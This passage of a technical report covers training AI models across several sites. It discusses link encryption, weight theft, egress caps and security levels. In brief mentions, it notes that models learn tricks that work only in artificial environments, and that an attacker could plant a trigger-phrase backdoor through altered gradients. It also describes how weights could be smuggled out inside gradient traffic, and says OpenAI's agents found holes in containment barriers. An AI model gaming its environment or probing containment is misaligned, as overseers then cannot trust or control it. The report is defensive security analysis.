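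Cursor also had to deal with small numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, so the trainer might adjust an expert that wasn't used in the attempt. The generating clusters therefore sent the trainer a record of which experts they had used, and the trainer used most of the same ones. With eight experts in each of 60 layers and two bytes per choice, these records would add almost a kilobyte per token. For 41 million tokens that is about 39 gigabytes, more than the 20-gigabyte weight update in the example above.

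Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain came from additional pre-training on code, and Cursor has published no comparison with a single-site run. The run does show that a trillion-weight model can learn from attempts generated on two continents.

If one site can no longer handle the updates, developers could combine this approach with DiLoCo. Miahi and Belilovsky tested several trainers that synchronise every eight steps, sending only changes large enough to affect the 16-bit weights and saving the rest for later. Their method matched ordinary DiLoCo in four models. In the largest, with 7 billion weights, it cut each message from 30.5 to 1.8 gigabytes.

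### Long tasks, tools and dishonest workers

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, can take very different amounts of time. Dzhulgakov describes sessions of around 50 turns that last five to ten minutes or more. With asynchronous training, the other chips do not have to wait for the slowest session, but a long session grows staler as it runs. Discarding the oldest sessions would bias training towards short, easy tasks.

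Li and colleagues therefore check how much the model's probabilities for the text so far have changed. If the change is small, they penalise the attempt less for the time it took to generate. They also discard more attempts when too many are waiting. On mathematics tasks, this matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Cursor instead loads new weights in the middle of an attempt, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent version of the model.

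The model also needs somewhere to use its tools. Cursor gives each attempt its own virtual machine with a full programming environment, and each of its clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. They don't have to be next to the GPUs, because fifty tool calls with a 100-millisecond round trip add only five seconds to a session. But every site that generates attempts must have access to enough virtual machines, and the machines must all behave alike. Cassano says models sometimes recognise an artificial environment and learn tricks that work only there.

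A developer that uses other people's machines must also check the work those machines do. A volunteer could save money by running a smaller model or stopping attempts early. In INTELLECT-2, each machine had to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations, taken every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the correct model on the finished text and compared the fingerprints. Checking the text this way is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. The validator can also check only a random sample of attempts, since the volunteers do not know which ones it will choose.

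Other checks prevented volunteers from choosing easy tasks or ending an attempt at an unlikely point. Rewards were harder to verify because the volunteers' machines also ran the tests on generated programs. Checking that a reported reward is within the allowed range does not detect a false reward inside that range. A company that uses only its own sites can skip most of these checks.

### A complete model at every site

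Generation saves bandwidth because each site can work alone, but every site must then hold a complete, ready-to-run copy of the model. This is true even if only the changed weights are sent, since a site needs the rest of the weights to use them.

Splitting the model's layers between two sites would avoid it, but every new token would then have to cross the link and return before the next one could start. This would add at least 10 ms per token over 1,000 km, or 100 seconds to an attempt of 10,000 tokens. Working on many attempts at once could keep the chips busy, but each attempt would finish later and be staler.

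Prime Intellect could give the weights of INTELLECT-2 to strangers because it planned to publish them anyway. A developer that keeps its weights secret has to protect a full, working copy at every site that generates attempts.

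## Encrypting the links between sites

An intruder can steal a model's weights without breaking into a site if the links between sites carry the same information. The training method determines how much an intruder can learn from a link, and the methods that need the least bandwidth are also the easiest to spy on.

### What a listener could rebuild

In synchronous data parallelism, a listener needs the weights at some moment, the averaged gradient of every later step, and the update rule. They can then make the same updates as the sites. With the simplest rule, a weight of 0.50, a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients of 2, −1 and 3 in three successive steps give

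0.50 − 0.01 × (2 − 1 + 3) = 0.46

AdamW's running averages come from the same gradients, so the listener can compute those too. The listener would have to know or guess settings such as the learning rate, but could recognise a wrong guess because the resulting model would predict text badly. The starting weights are harder to get. The listener could capture a set when a copy of the model rejoins training after a failure, because it downloads all the current weights, perhaps over the tapped link.

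With two sites, each sends the other its own total, so a listener who records both directions can add the two totals. In Epoch AI's 23-site ring, each finished piece of the gradient crosses every link except the one opposite its assigned site. A tap on any one link captures 22 of the 23 finished pieces, and a tap on any second link captures the missing one. The listener can discard each gradient after applying it, but just receiving the data, at 6 petabits per second (Pb/s) in each direction, would take a room full of switches.

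Low-communication training makes it much easier to reconstruct the weights from intercepted traffic, because the outer gradients still add up to the weights but are sent at a small fraction of the data rate. Compression offers no protection, since anyone who knows the format can decode the messages.

Decoupled DiLoCo exposes even more, because the syncer sends the learners the new weights themselves. If it sends one of 24 fragments per step, as in the tests by Douillard and colleagues, the last 24 fragments sent over the link make up its entire reference copy of the model, because the syncer changes a fragment only when merging it. With 5-second steps, a listener would need two minutes of traffic near the end of the run, and wouldn't need to know the starting weights or the update rule. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each would take two terabytes, which fits on one disk. Reinforcement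 learning exposes the model in a similar way when the training site broadcasts its weights.

Pipeline parallelism between sites reveals less, because the links carry activations and their gradients, which cannot be summed to recover the weights. A listener who tapped the links on both sides of a site would have the inputs and outputs of its layers and could try to train an imitation of them, but this would take a lot of computing and give only an approximate copy.

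### The taps of 2013

Intelligence agencies have tapped private links between datacentres before. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the American NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying traffic that Google and Yahoo each sent between their own datacentres, under a project called MUSCULAR. Statewatch's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* quotes the newspaper's account that the agencies copied "entire data flows" from undisclosed points on the fibre. According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013), the agencies collected millions of records a day, and Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged" at the interception.

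Tight security at the datacentres did not protect the cables between them. Google began encrypting traffic between its datacentres around that time, "almost a decade" before *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) described its later methods. A modern training link carries far more data than the agencies had to handle in 2013, but an eavesdropper on a Decoupled DiLoCo training run could ignore nearly all of it.

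### Where to encrypt

A developer can encrypt the data in the optical equipment, in the switches at the edge of a site, or in each server's network card. The further the encryption is from the chips, the more of its own equipment the developer has to trust.

Optical encryption works on the whole stream of data in a wavelength. *Automatic Intent-Based Secure Service Creation Through a Multilayer SDN Network Orchestration* (2018) describes hardware that encrypts the contents of each optical frame before transmission, and a matching device at the other site that decrypts them. Someone tapping the fibre cannot read even the packet addresses. Both sites need special hardware, and this encryption does not protect data within either site, including in the switches.

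MACsec, the IEEE standard 802.1AE, encrypts each Ethernet frame sent between two neighbouring devices. It hides everything except the Ethernet addresses and a short tag that holds the packet number. Each switch or router on the path decrypts the frame, reads where it should go and encrypts it again for the next hop, so the data is briefly unencrypted inside each device.

Encryption in the network card protects data all the way from one server to another. IPsec, the older standard, does this for internet traffic in general. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh explain why Google found it unsuitable for connections inside and between its datacentres. Google wanted a separate key for every connection, and IPsec hardware typically stores each connection's details in a table. At 256 bytes in each direction, ten million connections would take

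10,000,000 × 2 × 256 bytes ≈ 5 gigabytes

which is far more memory than an affordable card has. Google therefore designed PSP, a recursive acronym for PSP Security Protocol. The sender's software passes the key to the card along with each packet. The receiving card computes the same key from a master key stored in the card and an index number in the packet, so it doesn't need a large table.

IPsec and PSP leave the outer IP header readable, so switches can still route packets and mark them when a queue builds up. PSP can also leave part of the inner header readable, so that Google can tell which application the traffic belongs to.

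| Where encryption happens | What a listener on the fibre can read | Where the data is in the clear | Who needs to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical equipment | The optical frame's own control data | Switches, routers and servers at both sites | Everyone who can reach that equipment |
| Switches and routers (MACsec) | Ethernet addresses, frame sizes | Each device that decrypts the frame, and the servers | The operator of every such device |
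| Network cards (IPsec, PSP) | Network addresses, packet sizes | Servers | Those who control the servers |

The choice of method matters most when another company operates part of the route. With dark fibre of the kind WhiteFiber leases, the carrier supplies only the fibre, and any of the methods will stop the carrier from reading the data. If the developer rents an Ethernet service, the carrier's switch may decrypt the MACsec frames. Encryption in the network cards avoids this problem, and the developer can add MACsec or optical encryption to hide the addresses as well.

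Encrypting the links does not hide gradients from the sites that average them. In a ring all-reduce, each site has to decrypt the partial sums before adding its own values. This does not expose the model any further, because each site already holds a full copy.

### The cost in bandwidth and delay

MACsec adds about 32 bytes to each frame, according to *What is MACsec?*, an online guide. That is 0.8% of a 4,096-byte frame. In Epoch AI's design, this overhead would add 1.5 milliseconds (ms) to the 192 ms that the sites spend sending each gradient, which is negligible in a step of almost five seconds.

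Hardware encryption also adds little delay. *Physical Layer Encryption for Industrial Ethernet in Gigabit Optical Links* (2024) measured 192 nanoseconds to encrypt and about the same to decrypt. Light travels only 77 metres through fibre in the time both steps take. Software encryption is slower. In *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026), Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues sent 20,000 test messages through a mobile-network testbed and found that IPsec added about 60 microseconds each way.

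| Source of delay | One-way delay | Equivalent length of fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Optical encryption and decryption in hardware | 0.4 microseconds | 77 m |
| IPsec in software | 60 microseconds | 12 km |
| Light over a 1,000 km link | 5,000 microseconds | 1,000 km |

Even software IPsec would therefore add only about 1% to the delay of a 1,000 km link. But these tests used much slower connections than a training link, and poor equipment can perform far worse. The 2024 optical study cites measurements of commercial IPsec devices that took 50 to 350 ms and reached only 20% to 90% of the link's speed. Keysight (2021), which makes test equipment, tested three early MACsec devices and found that encryption delayed large frames more than small ones in all three. Cisco now advertises MACsec that does not affect latency, though a developer would be wise to test this with the large frames that training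 uses.

Encrypting in software would also take processor time. It used about 0.7% of Google's computing power, and Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh report that moving the work to network cards saved 0.5% of the total.

### Why the packet counter matters

MACsec, IPsec and PSP commonly encrypt data with AES-GCM. It combines a secret key with a number that is different for every packet to produce a stream of apparently random bits, then uses this stream to scramble the data. If two packets used the same key and number, they would have the same stream, which a listener could cancel out by comparing them. The listener might also learn enough to forge new packets.

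The original version of MACsec has a 32-bit packet number, which allows about 4.3 billion packets per key. A 400 Gb/s link that sends 4,096-byte frames uses them up in

2³² × 4,096 × 8 ÷ (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 352 seconds

or just under six minutes. At 800 Gb/s it takes less than three. The devices have to agree on a new key before then or stop sending. Seaman, in *GCM-AES-XPN Cipher Suites for MACsec*, a proposal from 2011, pointed out that a software upgrade can suspend key agreement for about a minute, which leaves little margin on a fast link.

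Seaman's solution was a 64-bit packet number, which IEEE's *802.1AEbw-2013* (2013) adopted. Each packet still carries only the lower 32 bits, and the receiver keeps track of the upper 32, so packets stay the same length. One key now lasts about 48,000 years at 400 Gb/s. Juniper's *MACSec* page requires the longer number on all listed interfaces that run at 40 Gb/s or more.

Encryption failures can look like ordinary network faults. In *MACsec interface eventually stops receiving packets when hardware offload is enabled*, a user reported a link that stopped delivering traffic after about 3.2 billion packets, three-quarters of the 32-bit limit on packet numbers, apparently because the devices failed to change keys. At 400 Gb/s, a training run over such a link would stall in less than four and a half minutes.

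### Encrypting a multi-petabit network

Routers sold for links between sites can already encrypt at full speed. Cisco says its 51.2 Tb/s 8223 router supports MACsec and IPsec at that rate. Computer Weekly reports that Broadcom's Jericho4 chip supports MACsec on every port at full speed. According to StorageReview, one Jericho4 system can have up to 36,000 ports of 3.2 Tb/s, a total of 115 Pb/s, which is far more than any site in Epoch AI's ring would need.

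Each end of a 6 Pb/s link needs 7,500 ports of 800 Gb/s. If half of the 64 ports on a Cisco 8223 face the link, each end needs 235 routers, and a site with two links needs about 470. The ring needs about as many switches without encryption, but routers with deep buffers and encryption probably cost more than the plain switches in Epoch AI's estimate.

Suppliers are also moving MACsec into the transceivers. Marvell argues that this is cheaper than adding it to the switch chip, where space is scarce, and that operators can replace a plug-in transceiver without taking a switch offline. With MACsec in the transceivers, the number of encrypting devices grows automatically with the number of wavelengths.

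Encryption adds very little to the run's power use. Mark Tinka, a network engineer, estimated in a mailing-list message, *Re* (Tinka, 2024), that optical encryption adds 0.6 watts at 400 Gb/s. If it adds twice as much at 800 Gb/s, the ring's 345,000 transceivers would use about 410 kilowatts more, or 0.004% of the run's 10 gigawatts.

Network cards can share the encryption work instead. NVIDIA offers cards that encrypt with IPsec or PSP at up to 800 Gb/s, and Broadcom says its Thor Ultra card does so with PSP at full speed. A developer could therefore use equipment already on the market to encrypt an entire multi-petabit network with little loss of speed, although managing the keys is harder.

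### Who holds the keys

In MACsec, the two devices on a link start with a shared long-term secret. An operator can install it on both in advance, or the devices can obtain it by identifying themselves with certificates. One device then generates a temporary key for the data and sends it to the other, encrypted with keys derived from the long-term secret. Semiconductor Engineering's *Industry Adoption Of Line-Rate Network Security Using MACsec* describes this protocol, MACsec Key Agreement, as a separate standard from the encryption.

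Using MACsec on every channel of Epoch AI's ring would require keys for 172,500 pairs of ports. If a developer installed the same long-term secret on all of them, one stolen router would expose the whole network. Separate secrets would limit the damage but require an automated system to create, deliver and replace them. That system would also be a target, because an intruder who controlled it could read every link.

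Anyone who steals an installed long-term secret can also decrypt traffic they recorded earlier, because the temporary keys for that traffic were sent over the same link, protected by that secret. Replacing these secrets often and deleting the old ones limits how much old traffic one theft exposes.

### Recorded traffic and quantum computers

A listener might also record encrypted traffic now and hope to decrypt it later with a quantum computer. AES with 256-bit keys would still be hard to break, because the best known quantum search would take about as much work as an ordinary search for a 128-bit key. The weak point is how two devices with no shared secret agree on a key. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so a listener who had recorded the exchange could work out the key and read the data.

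The threat depends heavily on how the sites train. Without the key, a listener can't apply gradients as they arrive and has to store everything. Over the 1.8 million steps of Epoch AI's run, one link would carry about

1.8 million × 2 × (22/23) × 144 terabytes ≈ 500 exabytes

in both directions. That would fill about 17 million 30-terabyte disks. With Decoupled DiLoCo, two minutes of traffic would be enough. A single full copy of the finished model, sent to another site at the end of a synchronous run, would be just as useful. Links that carry whole copies therefore need quantum-resistant keys most, even if they carry little data. A model may have lost much of its commercial value by the time anyone can decrypt it, but whatever dangerous abilities it had would still be there.

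The simplest protection is to install long random secrets in advance and use 256-bit AES. MACsec set up this way avoids the methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers, but somebody still has to deliver the secrets safely. Post-quantum key exchange replaces those methods with ones based on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve. PSP does not specify a key exchange, so an operator can adopt a post-quantum one without changing the packets or the encryption hardware.

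Suppliers' claims about post-quantum encryption are vague. Cisco advertises "post-quantum resilience" for the 8223, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the router encrypts with "post-quantum resilient" algorithms, but neither names a key exchange method. The claim may refer only to support for 256-bit AES. The datasheet for NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 card lists post-quantum cryptography for checking the card's own software when it starts or updates, which guards against forged software but does not protect recorded traffic. A buyer would have to ask how each product exchanges keys.

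### What traffic patterns reveal

Encryption hides the contents of packets but usually not their size and timing. Suppose two sites each send 16 terabits every five seconds. A listener who guesses that the sites exchange 16-bit gradients at every step can divide by 16 and conclude that the model has a trillion weights. A listener who also knows roughly how much computing power the sites have and what share of the weights is active can estimate the batch size from the step time. Gaps in the traffic show when the run fails or pauses, and the end of the traffic shows when it finishes.

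Sites can hide the timing and volume of their real traffic by sending dummy data whenever they have nothing else to send, so that the link always looks equally busy. The links often have enough spare capacity for this. In Epoch AI's design, they are idle for about 95% of each step. Optical encryption has an advantage here because optical equipment normally sends a continuous stream of frames, whether or not they contain data.

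### Altered updates

Someone who can insert equipment into a link can change the data as well as read it, and secrecy alone does not prevent this. AES-GCM encrypts data by flipping some of its bits, so an attacker without the key can flip a bit in transit and the same bit will be flipped in the decrypted data. Flipping the first bit of a 16-bit gradient value turns 0.03 into −0.03, and flipping a high bit of its exponent can make it extremely large. In Reddy's simulations, errors in one scale bit in a thousand were enough to ruin every run.

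Decoupled DiLoCo would be especially easy to damage if its links had no protection against tampering. Learners accept whatever fragment arrives from the syncer, so one forged message would replace a twenty-fourth of the model. An attacker could also alter a learner's report of how much data it has processed. Under the syncer's weighting rule, a learner that appears to have processed ten times as many tokens in the same number of steps counts a hundred times as much. Among eight otherwise equal learners, its share of the merge would rise from 12.5% to

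100 ÷ (100 + 7) ≈ 93%

A subtler attacker might try to steer the model, for example by adding small gradients that train it to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase. Computing these gradients would require a good approximation of the current weights. Keeping the weights secret makes steering much harder, but an attacker can still wreck a run without knowing anything about the model.

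Authentication stops both kinds of attack on the link. For each packet, AES-GCM computes a tag, usually 16 bytes long, from the key, the packet number and the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has almost no chance of guessing the right tag. The packet number also lets the receiver reject an old packet that someone has recorded and sent again, even though its tag is valid. Ordinary network checksums detect accidental errors but do not protect against attackers, who can recalculate them.

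Developers buying optical encryption should check whether it includes an authentication tag. The system in the 2024 optical study adds no data to the stream, so it runs at full speed but has no room for a tag. MACsec and PSP both include one. Tags don't need protection from future quantum computers in the way that secrets do, because nobody can go back and alter an update that the sites have already applied.

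An attacker can still cut the fibre or delay packets, which would look like an ordinary failure. A valid tag proves only that a packet came from a device with the right key. An intruder who controls a server at one site can send harmful updates with valid tags, and can read the weights there without attacking the link.

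## Protecting the weights when several sites hold them

Encrypting the links between sites protects the weights only while they are being sent. Every site holds a complete copy of the model in data parallelism, and so does every site that generates attempts for reinforcement learning, so a thief could steal the whole model from any one of them.

Most developers and governments now discuss the theft of weights using a framework from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concentrates on the weights because they embody the data, computing and research that went into a model. A thief avoids that expense and can run the model without restrictions, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and a search for real attacks. It lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, according to Hogan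 Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. These include running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords, breaking into buildings, tampering with equipment before delivery, and bribing or coercing staff.

RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
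| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which the company adopted in May 2025, fall somewhat short of SL3. They cover attacks by criminal groups and corporate spies, but not by states that target the company specifically or insiders who can already get access to systems that process the weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

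RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give as few people as possible access to them. Training across sites makes this advice harder to follow because each new site adds another perimeter to guard and another group of people inside it. The difficulty does not come from extra copies, since a single large site already holds many.

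### What each new site needs

The most detailed public plan for the highest security level, SL5, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

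Much of the draft concerns buildings, so a developer would have to meet those requirements at every site. The protected area needs unbroken walls, double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in, and shielding that keeps radio signals from leaking out. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, or 15 if it is locked away, so they can't also cover a site an hour's drive away.

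Staffing grows with the number of sites too. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the highest clearance to be present at all times. Covering two posts around the clock takes

2 × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours ≈ 8.4 full-time staff

before holidays and illness, or 84 people for ten sites. Each of them is also someone an intelligence agency could try to recruit.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Spreading a million chips across several sites doesn't change the number of checks needed, but each site needs its own inspectors and equipment.

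| Area | What each site needs for itself | What the sites can share |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Walls, entrances, alarms, shielding, guards | Designs and procedures |
| Staff | Cleared people on the premises | Background checks, monitoring for insider threats |
| Hardware | Inspection, protection against tampering | Assessment of suppliers |
| Software | Machines that run only approved code | Review, testing and signing of that code |
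| Links | Encryption devices at the site's boundary | Key management |

Adding sites hardly raises the cost of the shared measures, but a mistake in one of those measures can expose every site at once.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year that someone steals the weights from it, and that the sites are independent of one another. The chance of at least one theft from *n* sites is

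1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*

which gives 4% for two sites, 18% for ten and 37% for the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design. A 100-day run is exposed for less time, so with ten sites the figure is about 5%, provided the developer deletes the extra copies afterwards. Deleting them promptly is one of the cheapest precautions available, because the weights are most valuable at the end of the run.

Real sites aren't independent. They run the same training software, use equipment from the same suppliers and often have the same administrators. If every theft came from a flaw that exposed all the sites together, ten sites would be no riskier than one, and a calculation that assumed independence would overstate the risk by a factor of nine.

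This can also understate the risk. An attacker can choose the weakest site, and a developer that needs electricity quickly may have to accept rented buildings or less experienced staff. A larger network also needs more administrators with access to everything, which raises the risk at every site, including the original.

| Assumption about ten sites | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
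| All the risk is shared | 2% |
| Each site has 1% of its own, plus 1% shared by all | 10% |
| Each site has an independent 2% | 18% |
| The first site has 2%, and the nine added sites have 4% each | 32% |

The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable estimate of the figure. The range still shows that how a developer runs its added sites can matter as much as how many it adds.

After a security breach in 2026, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services in its research systems and reduced standing privileges (access rights that are always active), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

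### Caps on outgoing data

Large models take a long time to copy over a slow connection. An egress limit makes theft slower by capping how fast data can leave the protected area. At 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), a one-terabyte model would take 93 days to steal, which gives the developer time to notice. The same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens of the model's answers per second, at 4 bytes each, so the cap need not interfere much with ordinary use.

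Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress limits as part of ASL-3. It expects to lower them until stealing the weights undetected becomes very difficult, even for an intruder who already controls many of its systems. Because of the limits, the company has also had to work out what data leaves its systems and why, which makes unusual traffic easier to spot.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder controls all the software. They add that the model must be much larger than the data that has to leave. A link for training across sites does not meet this condition, because a gradient has as many values as the model has weights.

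The table shows how long a one-terabyte copy would take to leave over links fast enough for different kinds of training.

| Link | Rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One link in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design | 6 Pb/s | 1.3 ms |
| Synchronous training of a trillion weights, 5-second steps | 3.2 Tb/s | 2.5 s |
| The same model, merging every 100 steps at 4 bits per value | 8 Gb/s | 17 minutes |
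| The fastest links in Google's four-region test | 5 Gb/s | 27 minutes |
| Illustrative egress limit | 1 Mb/s | 93 days |

On the faster links, no cap on traffic volume can prevent theft of the weights while still allowing training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* would use the same conflict between network limits and training to prevent secret training. It proposes restricting networks so that chips can run models but not train them, and estimates that such limits would make training at least 350 times less efficient.

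### Can low-communication training rescue the cap?

Low-communication training seems to offer a way out, since it needs so much less bandwidth. If the cap is just high enough for training, then

time to steal the model = time between merges × (size of the stolen copy ÷ size of one message)

With 500 seconds between merges, an 8-bit copy and 4-bit messages, the theft takes 1,000 seconds, the 17 minutes in the table. SparseLoCo's smallest messages use about 0.22 bits per weight, so an 8-bit copy is 36 times as large as a message. Even then, making the theft last 30 days would require about 20 hours between merges, or more than 14,000 steps of 5 seconds each. Most of the original DiLoCo tests used 500 steps between merges. A thief could also halve the time by compressing the weights to 4 bits.

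A tight cap does help if training already uses nearly all the permitted bandwidth, because a thief then has to slow the merges down or use only what is left. If the spare capacity is a tenth of what training uses, copying the model takes almost three hours instead of 17 minutes. That is enough time for an automatic alarm to stop the transfer, but not for a person to spend several days investigating.

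Reinforcement learning works better with a cap on outgoing traffic, because most of its traffic flows towards the sites that generate attempts. A site that returns 160 megabytes of text every five minutes needs only about 4 Mb/s of outgoing bandwidth, and stealing a terabyte at that rate would take three weeks. The advantage disappears if the site also returns a record of which experts the model used for each token. On the earlier estimate of 39 gigabytes per batch, the link would need about 1 Gb/s, and the theft would take about two hours.

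The training site still has to send out weight updates. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes one-way links, called data diodes, for sites that run finished models. A similar link could deliver updates to a generating site without giving an intruder there a fast way to send the weights out.

### One perimeter around several sites

Another solution is to treat all the sites and the links between them as one protected area. The developer then limits only the connections from this area to the outside world and leaves the training links uncapped. These links run over dedicated fibre that connects only the sites, so an intruder inside one site can use them to reach only another site. The intruder gains nothing by sending the weights to a site that already has a full copy.

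A gateway at each end can also restrict traffic to messages between listed machines, of the expected size and at the expected times. This blocks most improvised thefts, but weights are hard to distinguish from gradients because both are long lists of numbers. A thief who hid one bit of the model in each gradient value could send an 8-bit copy in eight steps, or 40 seconds in the trillion-weight example, but would need an accomplice or a hacked machine at the other end to collect it. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring techniques may be infeasible at the data rates of AI systems, so inspecting the contents may not be practical either.

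The weights are therefore only as secure as the least secure site that holds them. Their security also depends on the fibre between sites and the equipment at each end, which Thiergart and colleagues don't trust enough for SL5. In their draft, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network. Any transfer above the egress limit has to go on encrypted disks that someone physically carries.

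Less sensitive parts of the developer's network may use long-distance links, with at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even this can stop the most capable states, and acknowledge that if it can't, training across sites "may prove infeasible" at SL5. If it can, an exception for training links would be reasonable but expensive, because at two devices per channel, each end of a link in Epoch AI's design would need 15,000 devices.

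They suggest one speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day on disks. The gradient of a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which is small enough to carry this way, but the delay is much harder to accommodate. A site that takes 5-second steps would complete about 17,000 between exchanges. If each update took 5 to 15 minutes, as in Composer 2, a site would still make 96 to 288 a day. That is far beyond the delays in published tests, so nobody knows whether training would remain stable.

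Standards in this area are still being developed. A datacentre security workshop held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate government framework. A developer planning sites today can't be sure that a design with long-distance training links will meet the rules in force when the sites open.

### Keeping the weights inside the chips

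Confidential computing reduces how many people and machines a developer has to trust at each site. A chip that supports it prevents the server it is installed in from reading its memory, and encrypts data before sending it anywhere else. The chip also produces a signed report on its identity and the software it is running, a process called attestation. A key server can check this report and release the decryption key for the weights only to a genuine chip running approved code. If this worked perfectly, an administrator at a remote site could maintain the machines without being able to read the model.

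All the chips in a training run have to verify one another and encrypt the data they exchange. Thiergart and colleagues require the chips to do this without relying on their host servers. Current products do not meet this requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Approved operations can also be dangerous in combination. If one approved program reads weights and another sends results, an intruder could run them in sequence to send the weights out.

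How much this protection slows training depends mainly on how much the chips communicate. In a 2025 test by researchers at the University of Southern California, each step of data-parallel training on four protected GPUs took on average eight times as long as on unprotected ones, and up to 42 times as long, because the chips had to encrypt, decrypt and check every piece of every all-reduce. NVIDIA has since added hardware encryption to the links between Blackwell chips and advertises almost no loss of speed, so the old figures probably overstate the present slowdown. A convincing test would measure a training run on thousands of chips.

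Physical attacks are a more serious weakness, and chipmakers generally don't claim to stop them. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge a report that an unprotected machine is safe. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's protections.

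The attack requires someone to open a server and insert a device, so confidential computing is useful against hackers who break in over the network but can't replace guards. This limits its value for a run with many sites, where the developer most needs help protecting the sites it can't supervise closely.

### Splitting the model so that no site holds all of it

With pipeline parallelism between sites, each site holds only some of the layers, and a thief has to rob all the sites to get the complete model. For two independent sites with a 2% yearly risk each, the chance of losing both parts is

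0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

which is a fiftieth of the risk at a single site. But this calculation depends even more on independence than the earlier one. If half of each site's risk comes from shared software or administrators, the chance of losing both parts is about 1%.

| Arrangement | Independent risks | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model at one site | 2% | 2% |
| Whole model at each of two sites | 4% | 3% |
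| Half the model at each of two sites | 0.04% | 1% |

Splitting the weights still helps in the last column, where the risk is half that of a single site and a third that of two full copies. To reduce the risk further, the developer would have to give the sites different administrators and, as far as possible, different software.

Dividing a model's layers among participants works technically, at least for small models. Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. The public run did not test whether participants could steal or reconstruct the layers they did not hold. A thief with half of a leading model would at least have a head start in training the other half.

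Splitting the model also makes the run fragile, because losing one site destroys part of the model. Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that volunteer projects must keep each part on several machines so that none is lost when participants leave. But each duplicate gives a thief another chance to steal that part. If four independent sites each hold one half of the model, so that there are two copies of each half, the chance of both halves being stolen rises from 0.04% to 0.16%. A developer could avoid most of this increase by encrypting the backup of each half and keeping the key elsewhere.

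Splitting the layers between sites usually protects the weights only until pre-training ends. A model split over a long distance generates text too slowly for most purposes, so the developer has to assemble it at one site for reinforcement learning and to serve customers. Splitting the layers is worth considering where bandwidth already favours a pipeline, but it only postpones the need for at least one site that can protect the whole model.

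### Training without the internet

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) attributes the decision to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models now use a stored copy of the web, and that OpenAI's own agents found holes in the new barriers when testing them.

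OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, sets out its wider approach. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The layers are mainly meant to contain the models, but the network boundary also makes it harder for a human intruder to send weights out.

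The rule need not prevent training at several sites, since a private link between two isolated clusters is not internet access. The developer needs dedicated fibre or a private network for that link, because an encrypted tunnel over the public internet would hide the data but leave equipment at each site exposed to outsiders. The developer also has to provide the stored web pages, software packages and other basic services inside the boundary, either at every site or over the private links.

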